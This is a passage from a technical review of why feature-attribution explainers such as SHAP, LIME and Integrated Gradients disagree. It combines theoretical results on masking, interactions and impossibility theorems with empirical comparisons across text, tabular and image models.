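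With baseline masking, the results also depend on the baseline chosen. A baseline of 0 for every feature reproduces the marginal rows, even though X₂ is never 0. If the baseline for X₂ is −1 instead, X₁ has a pure effect of −3, a partial effect of 0 and a full effect of 3. This is because raising X₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 3 when X₂ is −1 and raises it by 3 when X₂ is 1. Two explainers can therefore give the same feature opposite signs without either being faulty.

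### Tracing a disagreement to its source

Herbinger and colleagues prove one theorem for each source of disagreement. Suppose two explainers use the same masking rule and explain the same output. Their scores for feature i then differ by

φ₁(i) − φ₂(i) = Σ (w₁ − w₂) Δ(S),

summed over every set S that contains i and at least one other feature. Δ(S) is the interaction f_S computed from the masked outputs, and each explainer's weight w is 0, 1/|S| or 1 according to its interaction rule. In words, interactions account for the whole difference. For X₁ the pure and full effects differ by (1 − 0) × 3 = 3.

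This is an algebraic identity, so it assumes nothing about the data, but it covers only explainers that follow one of these three rules. Δ(S) can be nonzero even when the features in S don't interact in the model. For example, the model adds X₃ and X₄. Under conditional masking, they contribute 3 together, while their pure effects are 3 and 2.76, so Δ = 3 − 3 − 2.76 = −2.76. Δ is negative because the two features carry overlapping information, and this negative term is why X₄ gets 2.76, 1.38 or 0 in the conditional rows.

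The other theorem compares conditional with marginal masking under a single interaction rule. Let w(z) = p(z | x_S) / p(z) be the ratio that says how much more likely the absent features are to take the values z, given the features present. Define

δ(x, S) = E[(w(X_−S) − 1) · F(x_S, X_−S)],

where the average is over the marginal distribution. Applying the shared interaction rule to δ gives exactly the difference between the two explanations. When the features are independent, w is 1 everywhere and the difference vanishes. When only X₄ = 1 is present in the example, X₃ = +1 becomes 1.76 times as likely as usual and X₃ = −1 becomes 0.24 times as likely, which produces the extra 0.76.

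The theorem assumes that the ratio w exists. It does not exist when one continuous feature is an exact function of another, as with income in pounds and income in euros, so the formula fails where dependence is strongest.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove when the masking rules give the same result. For a linear model, marginal masking equals baseline masking with the baseline at the features' means. For independent features, conditional masking equals marginal masking. If the model is also multilinear (linear in each feature when the others stay fixed), all three rules agree when the baseline is at the means. They no longer all agree if the model has a squared term, because averaging a feature's squared values gives a different result from squaring its mean.

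They also show how much conditional masking can shift credit between features. They drew four correlated features from a normal distribution and fitted a model to 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which omits the fourth feature. At a correlation of 0.9, all four features had about the same pure effect under conditional masking. Calculated from the formula, the pure effects at the point (1, 1, 1, 1) are 6.5 for each used feature and 6.4 for the unused one.

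The unused feature's score correctly describes the information the feature carries about the output, but a bank would be wrong to read it as evidence of a shortcut. Marginal masking gives the unused feature a score of zero, but it requires running the model on combinations of inputs that rarely or never occur.

Not every explainer fits this scheme. In Sundararajan and colleagues' min(x₁, x₂) example, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole interaction to x₁, which none of the three rules would do. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that their framework only partly covers gradient methods and LIME and leaves out counterfactuals.

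### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give an account that takes in more of the gradient methods. They treat an explanation as a simple model g that imitates the complicated model f near the input x₀. The explainer picks

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where g ranges over a class G of simple models, ξ is a random change to the input drawn from a distribution Z, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g imitates f on the changed input. Han and colleagues call Z the neighbourhood. They require that the expected loss be zero exactly when f and g agree throughout it (up to a constant, for losses that compare slopes).

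They show that eight explainers fit this description with linear g. The two that are new to this report are C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds continuous noise, and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores by regression.

| Explainer | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₀ plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Slope of f |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Slope of f |
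| C-LIME | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | Output of f |
| Integrated Gradients | Points on the line from zero to x₀ | Slope of f |
| Gradient times input | Points on that line, ever closer to x₀ | Slope of f |
| LIME | x₀ with random features set to zero, weighted towards x₀ | Output of f |
| KernelSHAP | The same copies with Shapley weights | Output of f |
| Occlusion | x₀ with one feature at a time set to zero | Change in the output of f |

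Grad-CAM and several methods that alter the usual gradient calculation fall outside the framework.

According to this theory, explainers disagree because they approximate the model in different neighbourhoods with different losses. For example, at x = 1, replacing x with 0 leaves the output of sin(πx) at 0, so occlusion gives x a score of 0, but the gradient is −π. Both scores correctly describe the model on the inputs used to compute them. A single explainer's score can also vary with its settings. If LIME replaces absent features with zeros and fits its linear model with an intercept, its score for X₁ in Herbinger and colleagues' example is 1.5 when all perturbed copies of the input are weighted equally, and approaches 3 as the weights concentrate on copies close to the original.

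The framework also shows that explainers can disagree for reasons unrelated to interactions or correlation. For a linear model with weights w, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return w, and the other five return each weight times the feature's value. Suppose a score is 0.02 times years in the job plus 0.00001 times income, and the applicant has 5 years and £30,000. The gradient ranks years first, at 0.02 against 0.00001. Gradient times input ranks income first, at 0.3 against 0.1. The order reverses even though the model is additive and the features could be independent. Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement as a difference due to masking or interaction rules, so their theorems don't cover this case.

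Han and colleagues' best-known result is a "no free lunch" theorem. Let

d(f, G) = min over g of max over x of ℓ(f, g, 0, x),

the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in G can achieve over the whole input space. For any explanation g* whose loss is at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, another neighbourhood exists in which its greatest loss is at least d(f, G). The proof finds the input where g* is most wrong and takes as the new neighbourhood the straight line from x₀ to that input. The loss at the far end is at least d(f, G) by definition.

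For example, suppose f = 3x₁x₂, both features lie between −1 and 1, and loss is absolute error. Every linear g is off by at least 3 at one or more of the four corners, so d = 3. The tangent plane that the gradient describes at (1, 1) is exact there but off by 12 at (−1, −1).

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may extend far from x₀, so an explanation can be very accurate everywhere near the applicant and still satisfy the theorem by failing for somebody quite different. If f belongs to G, then d = 0 and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the explanation fails anywhere. Since the theorem concerns one explanation in two neighbourhoods, it doesn't imply that any two particular explainers will disagree about a given prediction.

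Han and colleagues warn that a test used to choose between explainers can be biased. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from World Health Organization data, then altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest, because a good explainer's lowest-ranked features should hardly affect the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. In each case, the test favored the explainers that change the input the same way it does.

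### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) study what a user can infer about a model's behaviour from its attributions. The user must choose between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises if the applicant earns slightly more, or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and may apply any decision rule to them. Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's success rates under the two hypotheses, each measured on the model for which that rate is lowest. Under the theorem's conditions, their sum can't exceed 1, which the user could reach by ignoring the explanation and guessing at random.

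The conditions are these:

- The explainer is complete, so its scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baseline.
- It is linear, so its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave differently near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

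Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal masking are complete and linear. The theorems don't settle the case of SHAP with conditional masking. The result for very local questions doesn't apply to the gradient, because those questions are about the slope, which the gradient gives directly.

Two models with a single input x show how a score that satisfies completeness can hide the effect of a small change in the input. Model A's output rises steadily, from 0 at x = 0 through 1 at x = 1 and beyond. Model B's output also starts at 0, but it climbs to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give x = 1 a score of 1 in each model, because completeness requires the score of a lone input to equal the change in output from the baseline. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B.

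One can take any model with many features and add a function h of income alone that is zero for this applicant and averages zero over the baseline. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP assign every feature a score of zero for h, so by linearity adding h doesn't change the explanation, whether h rises or falls around the applicant's income. The theorem needs a rich class of models because a linear model could not bend in this way.

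The same construction applies to a shortcut such as postcode. If h depends on postcode, the classifier relies on postcode for other applicants, but both explainers correctly give it a score of zero for this one. A bank would be wrong to conclude from their agreement on one applicant that its classifier ignores postcode.

This theorem is about inferring a model's behaviour from attribution scores, and later accounts often state it too broadly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and concludes that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. But the theorem applies equally when the explainers agree, as they do on models A and B. It is also a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP is useless on a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues address average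 behaviour separately, in a further proposition and in experiments.

Two other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions that score groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and finds that the order of a collinear pair amounts to a coin flip. So when two explainers disagree about which of two nearly interchangeable features comes first, the disagreement is weak evidence against either explainer.

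### Disagreement as information about the model

A user can learn something from the difference between two correct explanations that neither shows alone. If two explainers use the same masking rule, the gap between a feature's full and pure effects is the sum of all the interactions that involve it. If they use the same interaction rule, a gap between marginal and conditional scores is a sign that the features are dependent.

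Fumagalli and colleagues give an example from a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. The model gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81, compared with 0.54 when no words were present. The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects because it interacted strongly and positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable", so the model was treating it as a word that reverses what came before. The measures in the previous section would count these effects as a disagreement about sign, and a user might wrongly suspect a broken explainer.

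Disagreements caused by correlated inputs need more careful interpretation, because they depend on the data as well as the model. Suppose marginal SHAP gives postcode a score of zero and conditional SHAP gives it a large one. The classifier probably doesn't use postcode directly but does use something that postcode predicts, perhaps income. Whether that is acceptable depends on lending policy and can't be settled by comparing more explainers.

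Because accurate explainers can disagree, one explainer's disagreement with the rest is weaker evidence that it is wrong. If four explainers use marginal masking and a fifth uses conditional masking, the fifth will often disagree with the others because of the masking rule alone. A vote among them then reflects how many use the same masking rule.

### When disagreement does suggest a fault

Disagreement counts against an explainer only when the explainers share a masking rule, reference point, output and interaction rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends comparing the first three. The reference point includes the data that marginal masking averages over, because SHAP scores computed against all applicants and against approved applicants measure different things.

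Accurate explainers can also disagree because they explain different outputs, which is easy to overlook. Many classifiers compute log-odds and convert them to a probability at the end, and an explainer may work on either. Suppose two features each add 2 to log-odds that start at −4. The model is additive in log-odds, so each feature gets 2 under every interaction rule. On the probability scale, the output is 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. The conversion alone creates an interaction, so each feature has a pure effect of 0.10 and a full effect of 0.38.

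Once all four choices match and the scores are on the same scale, the explainers have the same definition and must return the same scores apart from sampling error. If a gap persists as the number of samples grows, at least one explainer is faulty. In theory, for example, KernelSHAP should converge to the exact Shapley values for the same background data, and programs can compute those values directly for some tree-based models. Han and colleagues show that C-LIME and SmoothGrad should converge to each other if they use the same Gaussian noise.

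When two explainers use the same definition, a disagreement between them is strong evidence of a programming error or a poor approximation. Comparing them can't reveal that the definition is unsuited to the user's question, because both share it. Comparing explainers with different definitions can expose that problem, but a disagreement between them may not mean that anything is wrong.

### The user who needs one answer

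Learning that several explanations are correct does little to help a user who needs one. Laberge, Batiste Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, put the user's question as "Which explanation should I believe?", and Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, note that practitioners have little concrete evidence for choosing. A refused applicant can't act on being told that income contributed 0, 1.5 or 3, depending on a convention. The bank could pick the convention that makes its decision look best and defend the result as mathematically correct.

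Theorists reply that users should decide what question they want answered before choosing an explainer. Han and colleagues argue that looking for the best explanation is futile until the user specifies a neighbourhood. Fumagalli and colleagues reduce the choice to four decisions: whether to explain one prediction or the whole model, whether to score single features, groups or interactions, which masking rule to use, and how much of each interaction to credit. For example, an applicant who wants to know how a higher salary alone would have changed the prediction needs a full effect with that salary as the baseline.

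This works for users who can state their question that precisely, but many can't. Choosing sensibly also requires some idea of which features interact and which are correlated, and users may have been hoping to learn that from the explainer.

Using a single explainer doesn't solve the problem either. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing about a complex decision function unless it comes with an assurance that the function is simple or that the explanation holds for nearby inputs. It therefore doubts that current local explainers could be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act.

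A narrow question may not require an explainer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on the inputs of interest, so the bank could enter the application again with an income of £31,000, then £32,000, and report where the decision changes. Another approach is to split the input space into regions where the explainers agree. Herbinger and colleagues' model has no interaction left among cases with X₂ = 1, and all three rules assign X₁ = 1 a credit of 3.

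## Measurements of disagreement on trained models

The theory explains how accurate explainers can disagree, but only measurements can establish how much they disagree on the models people ordinarily train.

### Text classifiers

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) starts from a dispute about attention weights, the numbers that set how much many language models draw on each word. Critics had argued that these weights are poor explanations because they correlate weakly with gradient times input and with the effect of leaving a word out. Other researchers then modified the attention mechanism and cited the weights' better agreement with established explainers as evidence that they were more faithful. Both arguments assume that the established explainers are a sound standard, so Neely and colleagues checked whether those explainers agreed with one another.

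They used two datasets of film reviews labelled by sentiment (SST-2 and IMDb) and three datasets for tasks that compare two pieces of text (SNLI, MultiNLI and Quora Question Pairs). On each they trained a BiLSTM, a fairly simple network that reads the words in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They then explained the models' predictions on 500 test examples per dataset with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the words. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients to estimate SHAP scores, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT to do the same.

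The average Kendall's tau between explainers was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. These averages leave out comparisons between an explainer and its own SHAP variant. Ignoring ties, two explainers put about 71% of word pairs in the same order on the BiLSTM and 55% on DistilBERT, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows some of the explainer pairs.

| Explainers | SST-2, BiLSTM | SST-2, DistilBERT | MultiNLI, BiLSTM | MultiNLI, DistilBERT |
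|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Attention also correlated weakly with the explainers, at 0.17 on average. But on DistilBERT, the explainers agreed with attention slightly more than with one another, so anyone who rejected attention for its low correlations would have to reject the explainers as well.

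Correlations that average near zero also vary a lot across inputs. In a follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the same researchers report that for DistilBERT on SST-2, the correlation between DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The two explainers must therefore have ranked the words in partly opposite orders for many reviews.

### Tables, news and photographs

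Krishna and colleagues covered more kinds of data with six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

| Data | Features | Models | Predictions explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 7 | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | 1,198 |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 20 | The same four types | 200 |
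| AG News (sentences from news articles) | Words | LSTM | 7,600 |
| PASCAL VOC (photographs) | Pixels or superpixels | ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 1,449 |

The researchers left the gradient explainers out for the two tree-based models, which have no gradients. For explainers that rely on sampling, they either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

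With the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for several defendants. The disagreement is milder than this suggests, because with only seven features, a pair that agrees fairly well on average can still have a negative correlation for a few of the 1,198 defendants. Random rankings would give negative correlations for about half.

The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in one pair agreed well with either method in the other. This held across models, measures and values of k. Han and colleagues' theory predicts the same pattern for a linear model, so much of the disagreement on COMPAS could have been worked out in advance from the explainers' definitions.

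On AG News, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. Chance would give about 0.02 for a sentence of 44 words, so the explainers had a little in common. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.27 with the other explainers, and KernelSHAP had 0.11.

The photographs produced the most extreme results, the correlations of 0.90 on superpixels and 0.001 on pixels mentioned earlier. LIME and KernelSHAP also shared 95% of their top features and gave 85% of them the same rank. However, Krishna and colleagues took their superpixels from PASCAL VOC's segmentation maps, which outline whole objects, so a photograph typically has only a few regions to rank. Two random rankings of three regions are identical one time in six. The explanations also stopped changing noticeably after about 50 altered copies of each image, which is consistent with a small number of features.

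The other pairs of gradient explainers also disagreed strongly on pixels. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed on COMPAS, but evidently not on a deep image network. The derivatives of such a network can be so erratic that averaging them greatly changes the map.

### Software defects and news summaries

Software engineers use classifiers to predict which parts of a program contain defects. In *Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?* (2022), Roy, Laberge and colleagues compared LIME with SHAP on such classifiers. They measured feature, rank and sign agreement, then proposed a way to combine the two explanations, according to Aswani and Shetty's *Explainable News Summarization* (2024).

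An earlier paper on the same task, *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021), tested LIME and BreakDown, a relative of SHAP that adds features in a single order instead of averaging over all orders. On 32 versions of data from nine open-source projects, neither explainer gave consistent explanations when the prediction setting changed. The researchers also inspected the explanations by hand and found that none identified the root cause of a predicted defect. They concluded that both explainers were unreliable. The second finding doesn't support that conclusion, because a classifier can predict defects from file size, for example, without any information about their causes, and a faithful explanation would then name file size.

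Aswani and Shetty studied summarization models, which raise the same problem as classifiers. They used LIME, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and attention to explain BART's summaries of 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset and PEGASUS's summaries of 500 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They treated each sentence of an article as a feature.

On XSum, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT but 0.10 between attention and LIME. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the highest correlation was 0.44, between attention and Gradient SHAP, and the correlation between attention and DeepLIFT fell to 0.38. Aswani and Shetty attribute the lower agreement to the articles being longer and more complex. The articles averaged about 760 words, compared with 431 for XSum.

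The figures for shared top sentences are weaker evidence that the methods agree less on longer articles. With k = 11, attention and DeepLIFT had a feature agreement of 0.75 on XSum and 0.60 on the longer articles. But if a sentence averages 20 words, eleven sentences are about half of an XSum article and under a third of a longer one. The chance levels are then roughly 0.51 and 0.29, and Cohen's kappa is 0.49 and 0.44, so most of the apparent drop disappears. The drop in Spearman's coefficient remains because its chance level is zero for articles of any length.

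### Counterfactuals and self-explanations

Brughmans and colleagues ran the largest comparison of counterfactuals, with 12 algorithms, 40 datasets and over 192,000 explanations. They describe the disagreement as alarmingly high and found that it depended mainly on the dataset and the type of algorithm. Disagreement between valid counterfactuals doesn't mean the explainers are faulty, but it creates an opportunity for abuse, because someone with several counterfactuals to choose from could include or exclude almost any feature. For example, a bank could give a refused applicant a counterfactual about income and withhold an equally valid one that changed only the postcode.

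A user can ask a large language model for both attributions and counterfactuals to explain its own output. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* compares the two for ChatGPT-5, Llama-3.1 and Claude-4.6 on its record-matching task. It measures the overlap between the features a counterfactual changes and the top attributed features, and how much of the model's own attribution falls on the changed features. Both measures were low for ChatGPT-5 and lower for Llama-3.1 with every prompting strategy tested. Claude-4.6 was more consistent. In most configurations, agreement fell further when the features were single tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole fields of a record.

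LIME and Integrated Gradients compute their scores from the model's outputs or gradients, but a self-explanation is more text that the model generates, so these results need to be interpreted differently from the others. Two self-explanations can agree because the model generates consistent accounts of its decision, whether or not those accounts describe how it reached the decision. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that either explanation is wrong, because the feature with the largest attribution may not be enough on its own to reverse a decision.

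### Which conditions go with more agreement

Explainers with similar definitions tend to agree. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP agreed on all five of Neely and colleagues' datasets, and so did the two matched pairs of gradient explainers on COMPAS. Broad labels such as "gradient-based" predict agreement less reliably. On AG News, Krishna and colleagues found higher agreement among gradient explainers than between them and the explainers that alter the input. But *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), which also studied text, found that LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, and that every pair that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input was in the group that agreed least.

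Results for one pair of methods don't reliably carry over to other studies either. Attention and DeepLIFT correlated at 0.64 on the XSum summaries but averaged 0.22 on DistilBERT. The second figure is Kendall's tau, which is usually smaller than Spearman's coefficient. The two studies also computed attention differently, and one ranked sentences while the other ranked words.

Explainers usually disagree more on more complex models. Neely and colleagues' comparison is the clearest evidence, since they trained both networks on the same data and the average correlation was three quarters lower on the more complex one. Krishna and colleagues found similar or stronger disagreement on the neural network than on logistic regression for both COMPAS and German Credit. This fits the theory, because explainers can differ more when a model has more interactions and curvature. Disagreement also varied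 with the type of task. On the BiLSTM, the average correlation with attention included was 0.42 for sentiment and 0.23 for the paired texts. Neely and colleagues suggest that a few strongly worded terms determine the sentiment of a review, whereas if two words contradict each other, it isn't clear which should rank higher.

The evidence on whether explainers disagree more when there are more features is mixed. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, which Krishna and colleagues attributed to the larger number of possible rankings. That is a chance effect, since the rank agreement expected by chance is 1/7 for COMPAS and 1/20 for German Credit. They then compared neural networks on four tables with between 7 and 128 features, using two measures whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. They saw no drastic change overall, but LIME and KernelSHAP correlated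 much less with the other explainers on the table with 128 features. Both estimate every feature's score from a limited number of altered inputs, which gets harder as features are added, so poor estimates may be part of the reason.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

All of these studies hold the model fixed and change the explainer. Explanations also vary when the model changes and the explainer stays the same. A bank might train five classifiers of similar accuracy that all refuse the same applicant, and SHAP might attribute each refusal mainly to a different feature.

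Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the SHAP scores of five models on 24 datasets. The models were logistic regression and four that combine many decision trees: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest. Their average accuracy ranged from 79% to 83%. The study used only the test cases on which all five models predicted the same class, 68% on average. Comparing each of the ten pairs of models on these cases gave 93,510 comparisons. The Spearman correlation between the two models' scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of them. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

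On the 20 datasets for which Thackshanaramana reports top features, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the top three. Two explanations that share two of their top three features still count as different. Only 8.0% of pairs shared none. With ten features, random sets of three would differ on at least one over 99% of the time and share none 29% of the time, so the models' top features had a good deal in common.

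The differences can still matter to the people concerned. Thackshanaramana took 200 people from a census dataset for whom XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class. XGBoost's main features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find reason for concern only in the logistic regression explanations. The explanations may reflect a real difference between the models, because logistic regression can't represent an interaction between, say, education and experience, and so spreads the credit over those features and others correlated with them.

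Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model causes the disagreement, and supports this with a controlled experiment on 20 datasets. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost's default settings, which the study used, involve no random sampling of cases or features. Changing the seed should therefore reproduce the same model, so the perfect correlation is weak evidence of how much models of one type vary. A separate experiment with neural networks provides better evidence. Two networks had an average correlation of 0.55, hardly more than the 0.51 between a network and a tree-based model.

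Thackshanaramana also used different SHAP programs for different models. TreeSHAP, which computes SHAP scores directly from the trees, explained the tree-based models, and KernelSHAP explained logistic regression. These programs can use different masking rules and explain different outputs (log-odds or probabilities), so their scores can disagree even when both are accurate. When LIME replaced both programs on five datasets, the gap between tree-tree and tree-linear agreement was 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, but removing the difference between the SHAP programs may also have contributed.

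To flag unstable explanations, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score. For k models that make the same prediction for a case x,

R(x) = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ(φᵢ(x), φⱼ(x)),

where φᵢ(x) is the SHAP explanation of model i, ρ is Spearman's coefficient and the sum runs over all pairs of models. It is just the average correlation. Thackshanaramana treats a score above 0.7 as stable and recommends that nobody present a single explanation as definitive when the score is below 0.5. In a test that computed R from four models and checked it against the fifth, the fifth agreed in 89.2% of high-scoring cases and 34.1% of low-scoring ones.

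The score depends on which models go into it. The average correlations that Thackshanaramana reports for each pair of models have a mean of 0.56 across all five models, or 0.66 without logistic regression. The score also measures how far an explanation carries over to other models, which is different from faithfulness. One classifier refused the applicant, and an explanation of that classifier can be correct even if the four others relied on different features. Conversely, five models that all learned the same shortcut would get a high score.

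White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, studied classifiers that can give each item several labels at once, such as the moods of a piece of music. White trained six classifiers on each of five benchmarks. Pairs of classifiers often relied on different features, even though they disagreed on average on only 0.4% to 10.7% of predictions. For one label in a collection of Enron emails, three of the classifiers ranked the same word first. For another label, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier shared none of their top 20 words in any of ten runs. This agreement was no better than chance, since two random sets of 20 drawn from about 1,000 words would share 0.4 words on average.

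White fitted a simple linear model to each classifier's predictions and divided its largest weight for a label by the average weight. When this ratio was high, meaning one feature dominated, the classifiers tended to agree on their reasons. The relationship had the expected direction on all five benchmarks but was statistically significant on only two, Enron and a protein dataset. Two of the other three had six labels each, too few for a firm result.

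The experiment also varied the type of explanation along with the model. White took each classifier's reasons from its own internals, such as the coefficients of logistic regression or the importance scores of a random forest, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing a coefficient with an importance score. Disagreement does not show that the classifiers relied on the "wrong reasons" of the paper's title, because several features can each be valid evidence for the same label.

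### Why these counts cannot identify the faulty explainer

The correct attributions are not known in any of these studies, so a low correlation between two explainers does not show whether either is wrong. On SST-2, for example, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT fell from 0.87 on the BiLSTM to 0.05 on DistilBERT. The two explainers return the same scores for a linear model if they use the same baseline, so they may disagree because DistilBERT is far from linear, even if both describe it correctly. Or the DeepLIFT implementation may have handled some of the transformer's operations badly.

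Krishna and colleagues suggest that explainers are more likely to produce "differently false explanations" as models become more complex. Their data are equally compatible with explainers that produce different correct explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that methods such as the gradient and KernelSHAP compute such different quantities that agreement between them would be surprising. An overall rate of disagreement also depends on which explainers the researchers include. If Krishna and colleagues had left out the gradient and SmoothGrad, their COMPAS results for the same model would not have shown the strong disagreements between those two and the other gradient explainers.

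Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging explainers by their agreement with other explainers. They argued that a ranking compresses a model's behaviour so heavily that many different rankings may be equally faithful. If agreement were a fair test, at most one of their explainers could be close to the ideal on DistilBERT, and researchers could not tell which one from the correlations.

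Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate SHAP scores, yet Neely and colleagues found that their correlation on DistilBERT averaged only 0.09. Unless the two programs used different baselines or explained different outputs, at least one was a poor approximation. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two are not interchangeable. To find out which was at fault, they would have needed the exact Shapley values for the same baseline. Computing those for a text of n words means running the model on up to 2ⁿ versions of it, which is over a million for a 20-word sentence.

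## Whether comparison identifies a faulty explainer, tested against known answers

When the correct scores require too much computation, some researchers look for a faulty explainer by treating another explainer's output as the correct answer. Others build models or datasets with known answers and count each explainer's errors.

### Resemblance to other explainers as a quality score

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into 41 groups, one of which is comparison with other explainers. The online version of their catalogue, hosted by the German research centre DFKI, lists 19 publications that use this approach. Some measure how closely a new explainer matches a trusted reference, commonly SHAP because of its theoretical grounding, or sometimes occlusion for heat maps. Others use no reference and treat high agreement among several explainers as a sign that their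 shared answer is reliable.

The catalogue also records an objection from Kumar and colleagues that if two explainers share a bias or an assumption, validating one against the other passes the flaw on. A close match is therefore only limited evidence that either is correct. Their paper, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), argues that the Shapley value, the most popular reference, has mathematical properties that people may not expect of an explanation. It advises against using the Shapley value except in narrow settings where its meaning is clear.

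*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a feature as relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule that guarantees the prediction. It proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can have a Shapley value that makes it look more important than a relevant one. In such cases, an explainer that reported relevance correctly would score worse if it were judged by its similarity to SHAP.

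A calculation with invented figures can quantify Kumar and colleagues' objection. Suppose a classifier has ten features, and two explainers each name the correct top feature with probability 0.8. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong features, both are right with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and both name the same wrong feature with probability 0.2² × 1/9 ≈ 0.004. When they agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.64/0.644 ≈ 0.99. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every prediction but are still right with probability 0.8.

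Real explainers probably fall in between. Suppose a common fault leads both explainers to the same wrong feature on 10% of predictions, and on the rest each errs independently one time in nine. Each is still right 80% of the time, but when they agree they are right 88% of the time. The common fault causes half of each explainer's errors, and it removes more than half of the confidence that agreement would add if all their errors were independent.

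### A test that counts only provable errors

The calculation assumes that the same answer is correct for both explainers. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) shows that this often isn't so. LIME and SHAP divide the output among all the features, whereas other explainers select a small set of features that would produce nearly the same output on their own.

Camburu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

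| Review | Output | Shapley contributions | Selected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | nice 0.40, good 0.30 | nice |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | good 0.42, nice 0.37, very 0.12 | very, good |

In the second review, the model never reaches its rule for "nice", yet "nice" gets three times the Shapley contribution of "very". The Shapley value averages over versions of the review with words missing, and "nice" would have raised the output in several of them. Both columns are correct, but researchers had been comparing the two kinds of explainer directly, for instance by testing LIME and SHAP against L2X, which learns to select a fixed number of features.

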